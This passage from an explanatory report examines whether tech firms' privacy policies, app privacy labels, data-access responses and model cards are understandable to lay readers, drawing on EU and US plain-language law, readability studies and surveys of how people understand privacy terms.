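# Are technology firms' transparency disclosures too specialised to help non-expert audiences?

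## What do technology firms disclose, and when does it help?

Technology firms disclose what personal data they collect, how they choose the posts and adverts people see, and what their AI models can and cannot do. These disclosures may be voluntary or required by law. Governments like disclosure because, unlike a ban, it lets people decide for themselves. That works only if people can understand what firms disclose, and most of the public are lay readers, with no professional training in law, data processing or machine learning.

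### Six kinds of disclosure

A firm's privacy policy is its full account of what personal data it collects, uses and shares. Meta's policy for Facebook and Instagram, for example, covers what users post, the devices they use and what they do on other companies' sites. In principle the policy is for anyone with an account, but Egan (2020), then Facebook's chief privacy officer, conceded in *Communicating About Privacy* that such policies are "often written by lawyers for other lawyers".

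A privacy label is a short, standardised summary of an app's data practices, shown in an app store and designed to look like the nutrition panel on food packaging. Apple has required these labels since December 2020, with headings such as "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Linked to You". The likely reader is someone deciding whether to install the app.

The notice explaining why a user sees an advert is even shorter. Facebook users can open a menu beside an advert, choose "Why am I seeing this ad?" and get a few reasons, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach people of a certain age in a certain city. Of all the disclosures here, this one is the most clearly meant for non-experts.

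People can also ask a firm for a copy of the data it holds on them. Anyone might make such a request, but the response usually comes in a format that suits a programmer. In *Disclosure by Design*, Norval, Cornelius and colleagues (2022) obtained several responses and found them inconsistent, fragmented and technical, with nothing to connect the data to the app it came from. They printed part of one, a file from an exercise-tracking app, after adding line breaks to make it legible. They call the common practice of responding this way the "data dump" and think it is of little use to anyone but experts.

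AI developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model or a product built on one, how it was tested, and its known limits. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI reported what outside specialists found when they tried to get dangerous help from the model, and how its answers changed after safety training. The main audience seems to be researchers and other developers, followed closely by regulators and journalists.

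Finally, some firms release source code, which only programmers can read. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, posted much of the code for its recommender system, the software that selects and orders what a user sees.

Firms publish source code for people who read code, so it is reasonable for it to be technical. Privacy policies and answers to data requests are more of a problem, because the law requires them for the benefit of ordinary people but firms, in practice, produce them for specialists.

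### From publication to benefit

To benefit directly from a disclosure, a lay reader has to notice it, read enough of it, understand it and act on it. Acting requires an alternative, such as another app, a setting to change or the option of refusing. The OECD's *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness* (2022), a review for consumer authorities in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, gives a similar list, taken from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A disclosure should contain the most essential information, attract attention, make sense to consumers and help them decide. Researchers measure these steps differently, using clicks on a link for notice, comprehension tests for understanding, and purchases or changed settings for action.

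A disclosure helps only people who open it, understand it and have a real alternative, so the losses multiply from step to step. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of users open a notice, 40% of those understand it, and 50% of those who understand it have a real alternative. Then 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04, so 4% of users can use the disclosure. Fewer will, because some won't bother. If the firm rewrote the notice so that everyone who opened it understood it, the figure would rise only to 10%, because 80% of users would still not open it and half of those who did would still have no alternative.

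Opening rates can be far lower than 20%. The OECD cites a 2014 study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers for retail software opened the licence agreement, and that those who did read only a small part of it. Replacing 20% with 0.2% in the calculation above gives four users in ten thousand. Software licences differ from privacy labels, so the figure can't be applied to them directly. But it suggests that any long document behind a link loses most of its potential readers before vocabulary can matter.

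Unfamiliar terms may be one reason that even short, prominent disclosures fail. In 2021 the OECD ran an experiment with notices about personalised pricing, the practice of charging customers different prices based on their data. The notices were short and large, and one accompanied every personalised price. Most participants did not remember seeing them, and the notices did not significantly change what people chose to buy. But recall varied with the exact wording, and the OECD thought some participants may have seen a notice without knowing what personalised pricing was, in which case the results would count a failure to understand the term as a failure to notice the disclosure.

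A reader who understands a privacy policy and keeps using the service may have got everything the policy was meant to provide. The OECD distinguishes disclosures meant to inform from those meant to prompt a particular response. A product recall is meant to prompt a response, and authorities can judge it by how many people return the product, sometimes against a target close to 100%. Privacy policies mostly inform, so unchanged behaviour alone is weak evidence against them. It is harder to dismiss when people say they object to practices they keep accepting.

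The OECD found no generally accepted criteria for judging whether disclosures succeed. An American standard for safety symbols requires at least 85% of people to recognise the symbol, but the OECD found few such benchmarks outside health and product safety. Authorities instead consider how an "average" or "reasonable" consumer would understand the text, and often a court has to decide this afterwards.

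Disclosures can also benefit people who never read them, which the 4% calculation does not capture. Norval and colleagues point out that activists and public-interest groups can help people use disclosures, and that regulators can treat them as evidence in an investigation. Egan adds that having to publish puts pressure on a firm to behave. When an intermediary, meaning a person, body or tool, reads disclosures and passes on what matters, other people do not have to read them. One competent reader may be enough, and precise technical language may even help that reader.

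### Wording, content and choice

People call disclosures "too specialised" when they fail for quite different reasons. The complaint covers three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence and remedy.

The claim about wording is that lay readers either don't know the terms or misunderstand them without realising it. For example, a firm might write "we process this data on the basis of our legitimate interests". A data protection lawyer would recognise "legitimate interests" as one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent, but a lay reader may take it as a general assurance that the firm is behaving properly. If wording is the problem, a plainer version should raise scores on a comprehension test. Readability scores would miss much of the problem because they estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences.

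Vague or incomplete disclosures lack information that readers need. "We may share some information with partners to improve our services" contains no difficult words, but neither a lay reader nor a lawyer can tell from it whether the firm sells location data. If even an expert cannot find the answer in a disclosure, plainer wording won't provide it, and the firm has to disclose more.

Clearer disclosures do not help readers who already understand them but have no real choice. A parent may know exactly what a homework app does with a child's data, but the school may require the app anyway. Where disclosure cannot solve the problem, the OECD suggests that authorities consider changing the choices people are offered, for instance by changing the default setting.

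In practice, making a notice easier to read can make it less informative. Egan quotes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on this "transparency paradox", in which a notice that records every data flow and exception goes unread, while a short, plain summary omits the details that matter most. Facebook had an obvious interest in presenting this as a hard design problem, since regulators were holding it to these rules, but that doesn't undermine Nissenbaum's point. The OECD also notes that firms have little reason to disclose information well if they expect it to lose them customers. Firms unsure what the law requires tend to add extra text to be safe.

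### The plain-language duties

European law already requires firms to write plainly, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Articles 13 and 14 list what a firm must tell people about its use of their data, and Article 12(1) requires the information to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" and in "clear and plain language". This standard covers both privacy policies and answers to people's requests for their data, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied it to explanations of credit scores. Breaching the information duties can cost a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Norval and colleagues cite the view of the EU's data protection authorities that the quality and comprehensibility of the information matter as much as its content, and conclude that the usual data dump falls short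 of the legal standard.

Article 12 of the GDPR requires firms to be concise, but it sets no readability score and does not require them to test their text on readers. The duty to tell people more has also made the documents longer. Degeling and colleagues, cited by the OECD, tracked the 6,759 most popular websites in Europe and found that the average privacy policy grew by about two-thirds, from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect.

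The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers online services more broadly. Article 14 requires providers to explain in their terms and conditions how they restrict what users post, including any use of algorithms. The explanation must be in clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language. Services aimed mainly at minors must explain their rules so that minors can understand them, and the largest platforms must add a short summary of their terms. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to set out in plain and intelligible language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them.

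Article 27 also puts this information in the terms and conditions, so a platform can comply with a clear paragraph that almost nobody opens. The OECD advises businesses not to rely on terms and conditions to convey anything important, and the FTC gives much the same advice about required disclosures.

The nearest nationwide counterpart in the United States is the FTC's "clear and conspicuous" standard. It grew out of a 1970 policy on television advertising, which required disclosures to be legible on any set and to have no music playing over them. The agency extended the standard to the internet in 2000. According to the OECD's summary, businesses should consider whether a disclosure is noticeable, easy to understand in its wording and format, placed where people will look, and close to the claim it qualifies. Technical jargon counts against a disclosure. The standard is broader than the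 European ones because it covers placement as well as wording, but narrower because it mainly concerns consumers whom an advert or a sales practice might mislead. California is closer to the GDPR, since regulations under its consumer privacy law require businesses to use plain, straightforward language in their privacy disclosures and to avoid technical or legal jargon.

The EU is revising parts of the GDPR, but the proposed changes have so far left the plain-language duty unchanged. The European Commission proposed the package, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, drafted its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) in June. That draft would replace only one paragraph of Article 12, Article 12(5), on when a firm may charge for a request or refuse it. It would keep the plain-language duty in Article 12(1) and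 would not amend the Digital Services Act. The member states settled their position on 21 October, when the Council announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a report for the privacy profession's trade body. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

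If the changes pass, they will affect what information people receive more than how firms phrase it. The June draft would let a firm skip the Article 13 information where it can reasonably assume the person already has it, but only if the firm does not handle large amounts of data, share data with others or make automated decisions about people. A sports club might qualify, but a social network would not. Another exemption, for reusing data in scientific research when informing people would take disproportionate effort, could apply more widely. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's version of the exemptions would let firms give generic information, delay it or withhold it, and that its new grounds for refusing access requests would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful uses of data. The Council's Presidency partly shared the second concern. In the Council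 of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to the member states, it resisted proposals to let firms refuse a request merely because they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive or abusive.

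## How hard are privacy policies to read?

The GDPR requires plain language but does not specify how to measure it, so researchers have chosen their own measures. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, they usually use length, vagueness and readability scores, which estimate how much schooling a reader needs.

### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

Studies of privacy policies often use the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid and colleagues derived in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. The result corresponds to a year of American schooling, so 12 is the last year of high school and 16 the last year of a four-year degree. The formula is:

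Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A policy averaging 30 words a sentence and 1.8 syllables a word scores 11.7 + 21.24 − 15.59, or about 17.4, which is postgraduate level. At 15 words a sentence and 1.6 syllables a word, it scores 5.85 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 9.1, which a 15-year-old should be able to read. The shorter sentences lower the score by 5.85 grades and the shorter words by only 2.36. A firm can therefore improve its score a good deal by splitting sentences, without replacing any technical terms.

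By this measure, the privacy policies of ordinary websites have become somewhat harder to read. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), Amos and colleagues collected about a million policies, mostly from 2009 to 2019. The median reading grade rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, and the median length from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, with faster growth after the GDPR. Popular sites had the least readable policies.

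Some American states set a minimum readability score for insurance policies, which suggests what legislators consider acceptable. Florida's is 45 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher means easier. In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), Wagner found that only 6.7% of website privacy policies in 2021 scored above 45, and the median was 31.8. Between March 2018 and June 2020, the schooling needed to read a policy rose slightly, by about two months, even though the GDPR and California's privacy law both took effect in that period and were supposed to make policies easier to read.

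### Chatbot providers

Companies that offer AI chatbots publish privacy policies that are even harder to read. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of the policies of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, that took effect between February 2021 and July 2025. To measure vague wording, they counted the sentences containing at least one word from a published list of obfuscating words, such as "might" and "sometimes".

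The average policy was 3,346 words long, with OpenAI's averaging 2,797 and xAI's 5,646. The median reading grade in 2025 was 15.74, close to the end of a university degree, and about 75% of sentences contained a vague word. The table compares these figures with the earlier results for ordinary websites and software that Tao and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Measure | Ordinary websites and software | Chatbot providers |
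|---|---|---|
| Median Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.9 (2000), 13.2 (2019) | 14.77 (2023), 15.66 (2024), 15.74 (2025) |
| Mean length | 2,178 words (2019) | 3,346 words (all versions) |
| Median length | 1,522 words (2019) | 2,901 words (all versions) |
| Sentences with a vague word | 72% (2021) | 81% (2023), 76% (2024), 75% (2025) |

The two columns come from different years, so some of the difference between them could be due to the passage of time rather than AI. Tao and colleagues chose old baselines because ordinary software policies written after 2022 may describe AI features. But the earlier trend doesn't look steep enough to explain the gap in grades. Ordinary policies rose 1.3 grades in 19 years, and at that pace the 2019 median would have reached only about 13.6 by 2025.

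The gap in length is less impressive, because the chatbot providers are well-known companies and the baseline includes many obscure sites. Among the 1,000 most popular websites, Amos and colleagues found a median of 3,303 words in 2018, compared with 2,901 for the chatbot providers. The chatbot policies are therefore roughly normal in length for a big website.

The difference in vagueness is also small, at 75% against 72%, and the measure is affected by sentence length, because a long sentence has more chances to include a listed word. If one word in twenty were on the list and they fell at random, 79% of 30-word sentences would count as vague, but only 54% of 15-word sentences. A firm could therefore lower its percentage by splitting sentences, without removing any vague words. The count also treats "you might need to update your browser" and "we might share your location" as equally vague,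 though only the second is unclear about what the firm does.

Individual edits show the problem better than the percentages. Mistral wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, and later changed this to "good practices". OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, turning a possibility into a commitment, and then restored the word. These words are all simple. Tao and colleagues suggest that firms write this way partly because products change quickly and one policy has to satisfy the laws of many countries.

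Their sample leaves out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover each company's whole business and would have added a lot of material unrelated to AI. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) does include them. Incogni, which sells a service for removing people's details from data brokers' records, assessed 13 platforms, including Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot. Using the Dale-Chall formula, which is based on sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones, it estimated that every provider's policy requires a college graduate's reading level. Incogni still found some policies noticeably easier to follow than others, and rated OpenAI's the easiest, mostly because of its long section of questions and answers.

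### How long they take

*Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) assumes that adults read silently at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the average chatbot policy takes about 14 minutes to read. OpenAI's policies average 12 minutes and xAI's average 24. The speed seems reasonable for this kind of text. In an experiment reported by Out-Law News, a legal news service, 93 people skimmed a 934-word privacy policy and answered questions about it. Most took between three and six minutes, or 156 to 311 words a minute. The privacy policy is rarely the only document to read. Most of the 13 social media platforms in the same paper had terms that would take another 15 to 30 minutes.

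In September 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported a higher figure for chatbots in *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026). LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The study behind the headline is hard to trace. Incogni's ranking covers similar products, but it grades policies by reading level, so it isn't an obvious source.

At 238 words a minute, the headline's 20 minutes would require a policy of 4,760 words, and among the nine providers in Tao and colleagues' sample only xAI averaged that much. At 183 words a minute, the speed of reading aloud, 20 minutes is 3,660 words, which is not far above the average chatbot policy. Including firms with one policy for everything would also change the result. The Australian consumer group CHOICE reviewed 75 privacy policies and found an average of around 4,000 words, but Microsoft's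 had 14,861, which would take about an hour. Without the study's sample and reading speed, 12 to 15 minutes is a safer figure for a typical chatbot policy as of mid-2025.

Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, cites a 2020 study by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which 74% of users skipped the privacy policy altogether. Those who opened the documents spent less than 90 seconds on them on average, though a full reading would have taken about half an hour. At 238 words a minute, 90 seconds covers about 360 words, or a tenth of the average chatbot policy. What these readers learn depends mostly on where the firm has put the information.

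### Information in the wrong place

Some of the information readers need is in other documents. Tao and colleagues collected 115 supplementary documents alongside the chatbot policies, including help articles, contract addenda and regional notices. Mistral moved its definitions from the privacy policy to its data processing agreement, so a user who wants to know what a term in the policy means now has to open a second legal document. Moving text out can shorten a policy, and may improve its readability score, while making the reader's task harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer AI tools that answer questions about their documents, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the firms know about the difficulty.

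American banks give customers several privacy documents that can contradict each other. Since 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act has required banks to tell customers how they share financial information. Most use a standard two-page form that was tested on consumers and has a table of reasons for sharing data, with a yes or no beside each. But the form covers only information connected with financial products. Tracking on a bank's website can fall under other laws, such as California's, and banks describe it in other notices.

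Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, examined the websites of the 2,073 largest US commercial banks and found that 45.3% of those with privacy policies had more than one. Of the banks with several, 55.2% indicated on the standard form that they did not share data with outside companies for marketing but disclosed such sharing in another policy. These made up about a quarter of the banks with privacy policies. The median bank's text needed a college reading level, so customers are most likely to get through the simpler standard form. In these cases the form gives the wrong impression, even if each statement is accurate for the data it covers. Readability scores can't detect such contradictions because they only measure how hard each document is to read.

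Some policies also contradict themselves. Andow and colleagues, cited by Xian and colleagues, found contradictions in the policies of 14.2% of 11,430 apps.

Brackin looked at a subtler problem, in which a policy includes the specific statement but puts it under a heading that most readers have reason to ignore. For example, a policy might say in its general part that the firm "may share information with partners", and say only under "Your California Privacy Rights" that it sells personal data to advertisers. Someone in Ohio would sensibly skip the California section and miss the clearest account of what happens to their own data.

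Brackin found 282 possible instances of this at 77 of 123 major companies. A stricter count, limited to types of data practice that human annotators had checked in earlier research, gave 138 instances at 54 companies. Brackin selected the companies deliberately, so the proportions don't apply to firms in general. The study also didn't test whether people skip sections addressed to other states. Brackin infers that they do from research on how readers use headings, and describes the work as generating a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible, given how little time people spend reading policies.

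Some of the cases may have an innocent explanation. California's law counts an exchange for any valuable benefit as a "sale", even if no money changes hands, so a firm might use the word in the California section and call the same arrangement "sharing" elsewhere. But the reader in Ohio is still no better informed. Californian law doesn't require a separate section, according to Brackin, and firms could easily fix this by describing their practices in the main text and keeping the regional sections for procedures, such as how to opt out.

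### What the scores leave out

Researchers use readability scores because they are repeatable and easy to apply to a million documents, but different formulas give different results. For the median policy of 2021, Wagner got 16.7 years of education from one formula and 13.4 from another, which is the difference between a finished degree and the first or second year of one. *Privacy at Scale* (2020), by Srinath, Wilson and Giles, applied four formulas to about a million policies because no single one captures readability fully. Even the most lenient put the average policy at the level of a first-year college student. The general conclusion that policies are hard to read therefore holds whichever formula is used, but a difference of one or two grades between studies means little unless they used the same one.

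The formulas also ignore meaning. "We keep your photos" and "We sell your photos" get the same grade because they have the same number of words and syllables, and scrambling the second into "photos your sell we" would not change its grade. A short word with a technical sense, such as "cookie", counts as easy, so researchers also need tests of particular terms. *SoK* reports that many researchers use Flesch scores to measure vagueness, which is odd because a vague sentence such as "We may share some data" scores as very easy.

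Readability formulas also don't measure relevance. Adding ten paragraphs about things the reader doesn't care about leaves the score unchanged if the new sentences are as short as the old ones. *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a text by the decisions people make after reading it. Two of the researchers are economists at the Federal Trade Commission.

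In one study, 300 people recruited online each made 36 decisions about whether to accept the privacy policy of an imaginary app. For each policy, participants saw a list of five "red flags", such as use of the phone's location. A policy with two or fewer of them was good, and one with three or more was bad. Participants started each round with 50 coins, which they kept if they rejected the policy. Accepting a good policy won them a further 0, 5 or 50 coins, depending on the round, and accepting a bad one lost them the same amount. The coins from one round, picked at random, became tickets for an $8 prize.

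The researchers varied the text in two ways. Some versions used short, separate statements, and others used long legalistic paragraphs. Some covered only the five practices that mattered, and others also covered ten that didn't.

The researchers then plotted accuracy, the share of correct decisions, against the amount at stake. If people decide well even when little is at stake, the text must be easy to use. If they decide well only when there is a lot to win, understanding the text took effort. Half the policies were good, so rejecting everything gives 50% accuracy with no effort. The benefit of the text, minus the effort of reading it, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line, from zero stakes to the highest. Bucher and colleagues show that this follows if people weigh the effort of reading against what they stand to gain. They scale the area so that perfect decisions at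 every level of stakes score 100% and guessing scores 0%.

Suppose accuracy is 60% with nothing at stake, 70% with 5 coins at stake and 75% with 50. These stakes change the chance of winning the prize by 0, 0.05 and 0.5. If we plot accuracy against these changes and join the points with straight lines, the area between the lines and 50% accuracy is 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.225, or about 0.109. The largest possible area is 0.25, so the text scores about 43%.

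Participants did best with the short versions with no irrelevant items, and worst with the long-winded versions with ten. The irrelevant items hurt performance more than the legalistic style did. Texts with better Flesch scores tended to produce better decisions, so the Flesch score agreed with the new measure to some extent. But it reflected only the change in style, not the effect of the extra items.

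Irrelevant items made people reject more good policies, while long-winded wording made them accept more bad ones. Raising the stakes reduced the second error much less than the first. This is a problem for anyone relying on firms to simplify their own policies, because a firm that wants people to click "accept" can gain from verbose text, even if it doesn't write that way on purpose.

A test like this costs more than running a formula, but Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has a similar requirement. Under its Consumer Duty rules, financial firms must test whether customers understand the information they receive.

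The experiment still tested readers under more favourable conditions than real life. Participants had to scroll to the end of every policy, knew which five practices to look for, and had a financial incentive to answer correctly. They could also hover over a symbol beside each red flag for an explanation, so the results don't show how people cope with unfamiliar terms without one.

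## Do lay readers understand the technical terms?

In the red-flag experiment, people could open an explanation of each practice. Readers of real disclosures rarely can, so other researchers have asked people to say what the terms mean without help. Most people misunderstand many of the terms, and everyday words such as "sensitive" and "sale" confuse them at least as much as obvious jargon.

### Privacy labels

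Privacy labels should be the easiest disclosures to understand, since they are short and Apple and Google each chose a fixed set of terms for them. Keswani, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, tested those terms in two online surveys of Americans. In the smaller one, 24 iPhone users and 22 Android users defined the terms from their own phone's app store or sorted types of data into the labels' categories. The researchers marked the answers against the definitions that Apple and Google give app developers. For 82 of the 116 terms, at least two-thirds of people more or less understood the meaning. Almost everyone understood "Name", "Photos" and "Email Address".

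The larger survey tested 27 of the failed terms on 383 people who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options came from mistakes people had made in the smaller survey. The table shows some of the results.

| Term | Meaning on the label | Correct | A common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Info (Apple) | Specific traits, such as ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and biometric data | 4.7% | Includes names, phone numbers and addresses (74.9%) |
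| Diagnostics (Google) | The app's technical performance, such as loading time | 8.9% | Includes general information about the phone (69.2%) |
| Device ID (Apple) | A code unique to one device | 9.6% | Includes details that don't identify the device, such as its model (75.5%) |
| App Interactions (Google) | What the user taps and visits in the app | 19.0% | Exchanges between one app and another (40.8%) |
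| Developer Communications (Google) | Using data to send the user news or notifications | 29.5% | Using data to improve the app (29.8%) |
| Data Used to Track You (Apple) | Data tied to a person or device and used for targeted adverts or sold to a data broker | 40.9% | Any online tracking (37.3%) |
| Data Not Linked to You (Apple) | Data that nobody can tie back to the user | 49.3% | Any data that doesn't specifically identify the user (31.9%) |

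Some of these scores understate what people understood. Three-quarters of people correctly linked "Diagnostics" with loading time and battery life, but most of them got no credit because they also ticked things that Google files elsewhere, such as crash reports. The misreading of "Device ID" matters more, because someone who thinks it means the phone's model will mistake a code that identifies their particular phone for a harmless detail.

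Reading a term too broadly can mislead people in either direction. Someone who thinks "Sensitive Info" covers phone numbers will overestimate what an app collects if the term appears on its label. If the term doesn't appear, they may conclude that the app doesn't collect their phone number, although Apple lists phone numbers under a different heading. Mistakes about what a label leaves out are probably more harmful, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check. Of the 22 Android users, 21 thought apps had to report sharing data with governments in response to legal requests, but Google doesn't require that.

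Terms containing "Other" confused people for a similar reason. "Other User Content" means user content not covered by the other items on Apple's full list, which users never see. When a label showed photos, gameplay content and "Other User Content", 56.7% of people thought the last item included audio. Audio has its own entry on the full list, so a label that omits it is supposed to mean that the app doesn't collect any. Nearly half thought "Other App Performance Data" meant data about the performance of other apps.

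Better wording seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. Of the terms people defined in their own words, 85% of Google's passed as understood, compared with 51% of Apple's. Only two of the 24 iPhone users understood "Sensitive Info". Google covers much of the same information with separate terms, "Race and Ethnicity", "Political or Religious Beliefs" and "Sexual Orientation", and Android users understood all three. Google's "In-app Search History" also passed, while Apple's "Search History" failed because people thought it included searches in their browser.

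But the groups were small and each saw only one company's terms, so differences between iPhone and Android owners could explain part of the gap. Keswani and colleagues also suggest new terms, such as "Data Used for Targeted Advertising" in place of "Data Used to Track You". They did not test these terms and advise testing any new term with users before adopting it.

### Terms in privacy policies

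People also do badly on the more obviously technical terms in privacy policies. *Defining Privacy* (Tang, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 800 Americans about terms such as "pixel tag", a tiny invisible image that lets a company see when someone opens a page. On average, people answered 40% of the questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, and said they didn't know for the other 11%. The researchers chose mostly terms that people had struggled with in a pilot, so the 40% applies only to the difficult vocabulary in policies.

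Wrong answers outnumbered "I don't know" by more than four to one. That is worrying because people who have a plausible but wrong meaning in mind have no reason to look the term up. Two-thirds of respondents thought data in "local storage" was kept on the company's premises or in their own area, when it is kept on their own device. "Device fingerprinting" means recognising a device from its combination of settings and features, but 28% thought it meant unlocking a phone with a finger.

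The term "privacy policy" also misleads people. When asked what it means, 71% of respondents wrongly chose an answer describing it as a promise to protect data, keep it confidential or ask for consent. When the question used "data use policy" instead, only 39% chose a wrong answer. This is better evidence for changing a term than the comparison of Apple's and Google's labels, because both questions were part of the same survey.

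The two surveys also show how hard it is to learn the right meaning of a term. Tang and colleagues counted people as understanding "tracking" if they took it to mean recording which sites someone visits and what they do there, and 51% did. Much the same definition is the most common wrong answer about Apple's labels. It is wrong there because Apple uses "track" only for data that firms use for targeted adverts or sell to brokers. So someone who has learned the usual meaning of "tracking" will still misread the label.

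A technical background helped very little. People with one got 42% of the definitions right, compared with 38% for everyone else, but they said "I don't know" only 4% of the time, compared with 15%. Many people who work with computers are therefore lay readers of privacy policies too.

Online surveys miss some of the people who struggle most. For *Generational Differences in Understandings of Privacy Terminology*, Moremen, Hoogsteden and Birrell (2024) visited a primary school, a group of colleges and a retirement community. They asked 14 children aged 10 or 11, 15 adults aged 18 to 23 and 11 retired people, nearly all over 70, to define eight terms in their own words. About 60% of all answers, and 80% of those from the retired people, were "I don't know". For "pixel tag", 31 of the 40 people said they didn't know, and only three young adults had even a vague idea.

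The young adults did best. Thirteen of the 15 had at least a rough idea of what a cookie was, compared with five of the 11 retired people. The age groups also failed in different ways. Ten of the retired people said they didn't know what device fingerprinting was, while six of the children confidently described it as unlocking a device with a finger.

The results differ from the online survey's partly because people can guess at a multiple-choice question more easily than they can write a definition. The study had only 40 participants, too few to give reliable percentages for any age group. But they came from a wealthy area and private colleges, so a more typical group would probably have known less.

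### More confidence, mixed accuracy

Someone who misreads a disclosure may become more confident without being better informed. Frik, Mitra and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect with health apps, where mistakes can expose medical information, in *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet*. They showed each of 855 American Android users the Google Play description of one of ten telehealth apps, which people use to book or attend medical appointments. Participants said what data they thought the app collected, who received it and how confident they were. They then saw the app's full privacy label for at least 90 seconds and answered the same questions again.

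Confidence rose for 58% of people and fell for 9%. The share with low confidence dropped from 49% to 17%.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared people's expectations with recordings of the data each app had sent over the internet during earlier tests, and counted how often people failed to expect something the app did. After seeing the label, fewer people missed the collection of data about how they used the app (34%, down from 54%) or about their device (32%, down from 47%). But more people missed the collection of health information (17%, up from 10%) and insurance details (23%, up from 14%). The most common error was failing to expect that an app sent data to outside advertising companies. About two-thirds of people missed this when it happened, and the label made no significant difference.

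The gains may be smaller than they look because Frik and colleagues counted only missed practices, so anyone who assumed that an app collected everything would get a perfect score. The share of people who ticked "all of the above" for data types rose from 17% to 26%, which lowers the error rate even if those people learned nothing specific.

Some of the losses may not be the readers' fault, though. App developers fill in the labels themselves and often make mistakes, so a person can read a label correctly and still be misinformed. Google's labels also don't name the companies that receive the data, which would explain why people learned so little about advertisers. Nobody in the study answered the questions twice without seeing a label, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the label and how much from thinking about the questions again.

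Even so, the rise in confidence was much larger and more consistent than any gain in accuracy. But among people who still had low confidence after reading the label, 29% blamed jargon, up from 11% before.

### Ordinary words with legal meanings

Legal terms are hard to spot when they look like ordinary words. In *Fighting the Fog*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood the terms that California's consumer privacy law had brought into privacy policies. They showed each of 364 Californians passages from one of nine real policies, with the company's name removed, and asked what the company could do with their data. Three of the researchers, all specialists in privacy law and practice, agreed on the correct answers.

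The law gave people the right to opt out of the "sale" of their data. Survey participants were asked whether a company could still pass an opted-out customer's name and address to an advertising company if it got no revenue in return. The specialists thought it probably could, because a sale requires something of value in exchange. Only about a third of the participants whose passage came from a company that admitted to some kind of sale agreed. Many of the others thought the opt-out covered this case, or all sharing. When the advertising company would hand over part of its revenue, 80% of the people asked about this case correctly thought the opt-out would stop the transfer. Most people recognised a sale for money, but they expected opting out to protect them more than it did.

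People made the opposite mistake with "service provider". In Californian law, the term means a company that handles data for a firm under a contract that limits what it can do with the data. A firm that deletes a customer's data must tell its service providers to delete it too. Only 35% of people thought this would apply to a marketing company working as a service provider. One of the nine policies stated the duty outright, but some readers still missed it, apparently because a marketing company didn't sound like a service provider. Believing they had less protection than they did is less harmful than the reverse, but it could discourage people from asking for deletion.

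This sample should have done well, because about three-quarters had a degree, compared with 35% of Californians. But the passages were also part of the problem. In 28% of their explanations, people reasonably complained that the passage didn't clearly settle the question. The researchers also examined 86 policies from popular websites. In 47 of them, the company said it did not sell personal information, yet 34 of those also mentioned sharing data with advertisers or using it for targeted adverts. Other companies with apparently similar practices called them sales. Even a lawyer can't learn much from the word if companies use it so differently. California amended the law from January 2023, so some of the specialists' answers may be out of date, but readers still face the same problem whenever a law gives a common word a narrower or wider meaning than usual.

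Readers without legal training also interpret missing information differently from experts. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Reidenberg and others of how people read a privacy policy that doesn't mention a practice. Non-experts often thought it was unclear whether the company could engage in the practice, while experts more often knew that it was allowed to.

### Naming a technique or stating its effect

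Even people who can define a term may not know what it means for them. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to data or statistics so that analysts can learn about a group without learning much about any one person. A firm could name the technique ("We use differential privacy") or describe how it works ("We add random noise to your data"), but users would not learn from either sentence who could still find out something about them.

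Suppose a developer wants to know how many users have visited a health app's page on depression. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A phone whose owner visited the page therefore reports "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and any other phone does so with probability 0.25.

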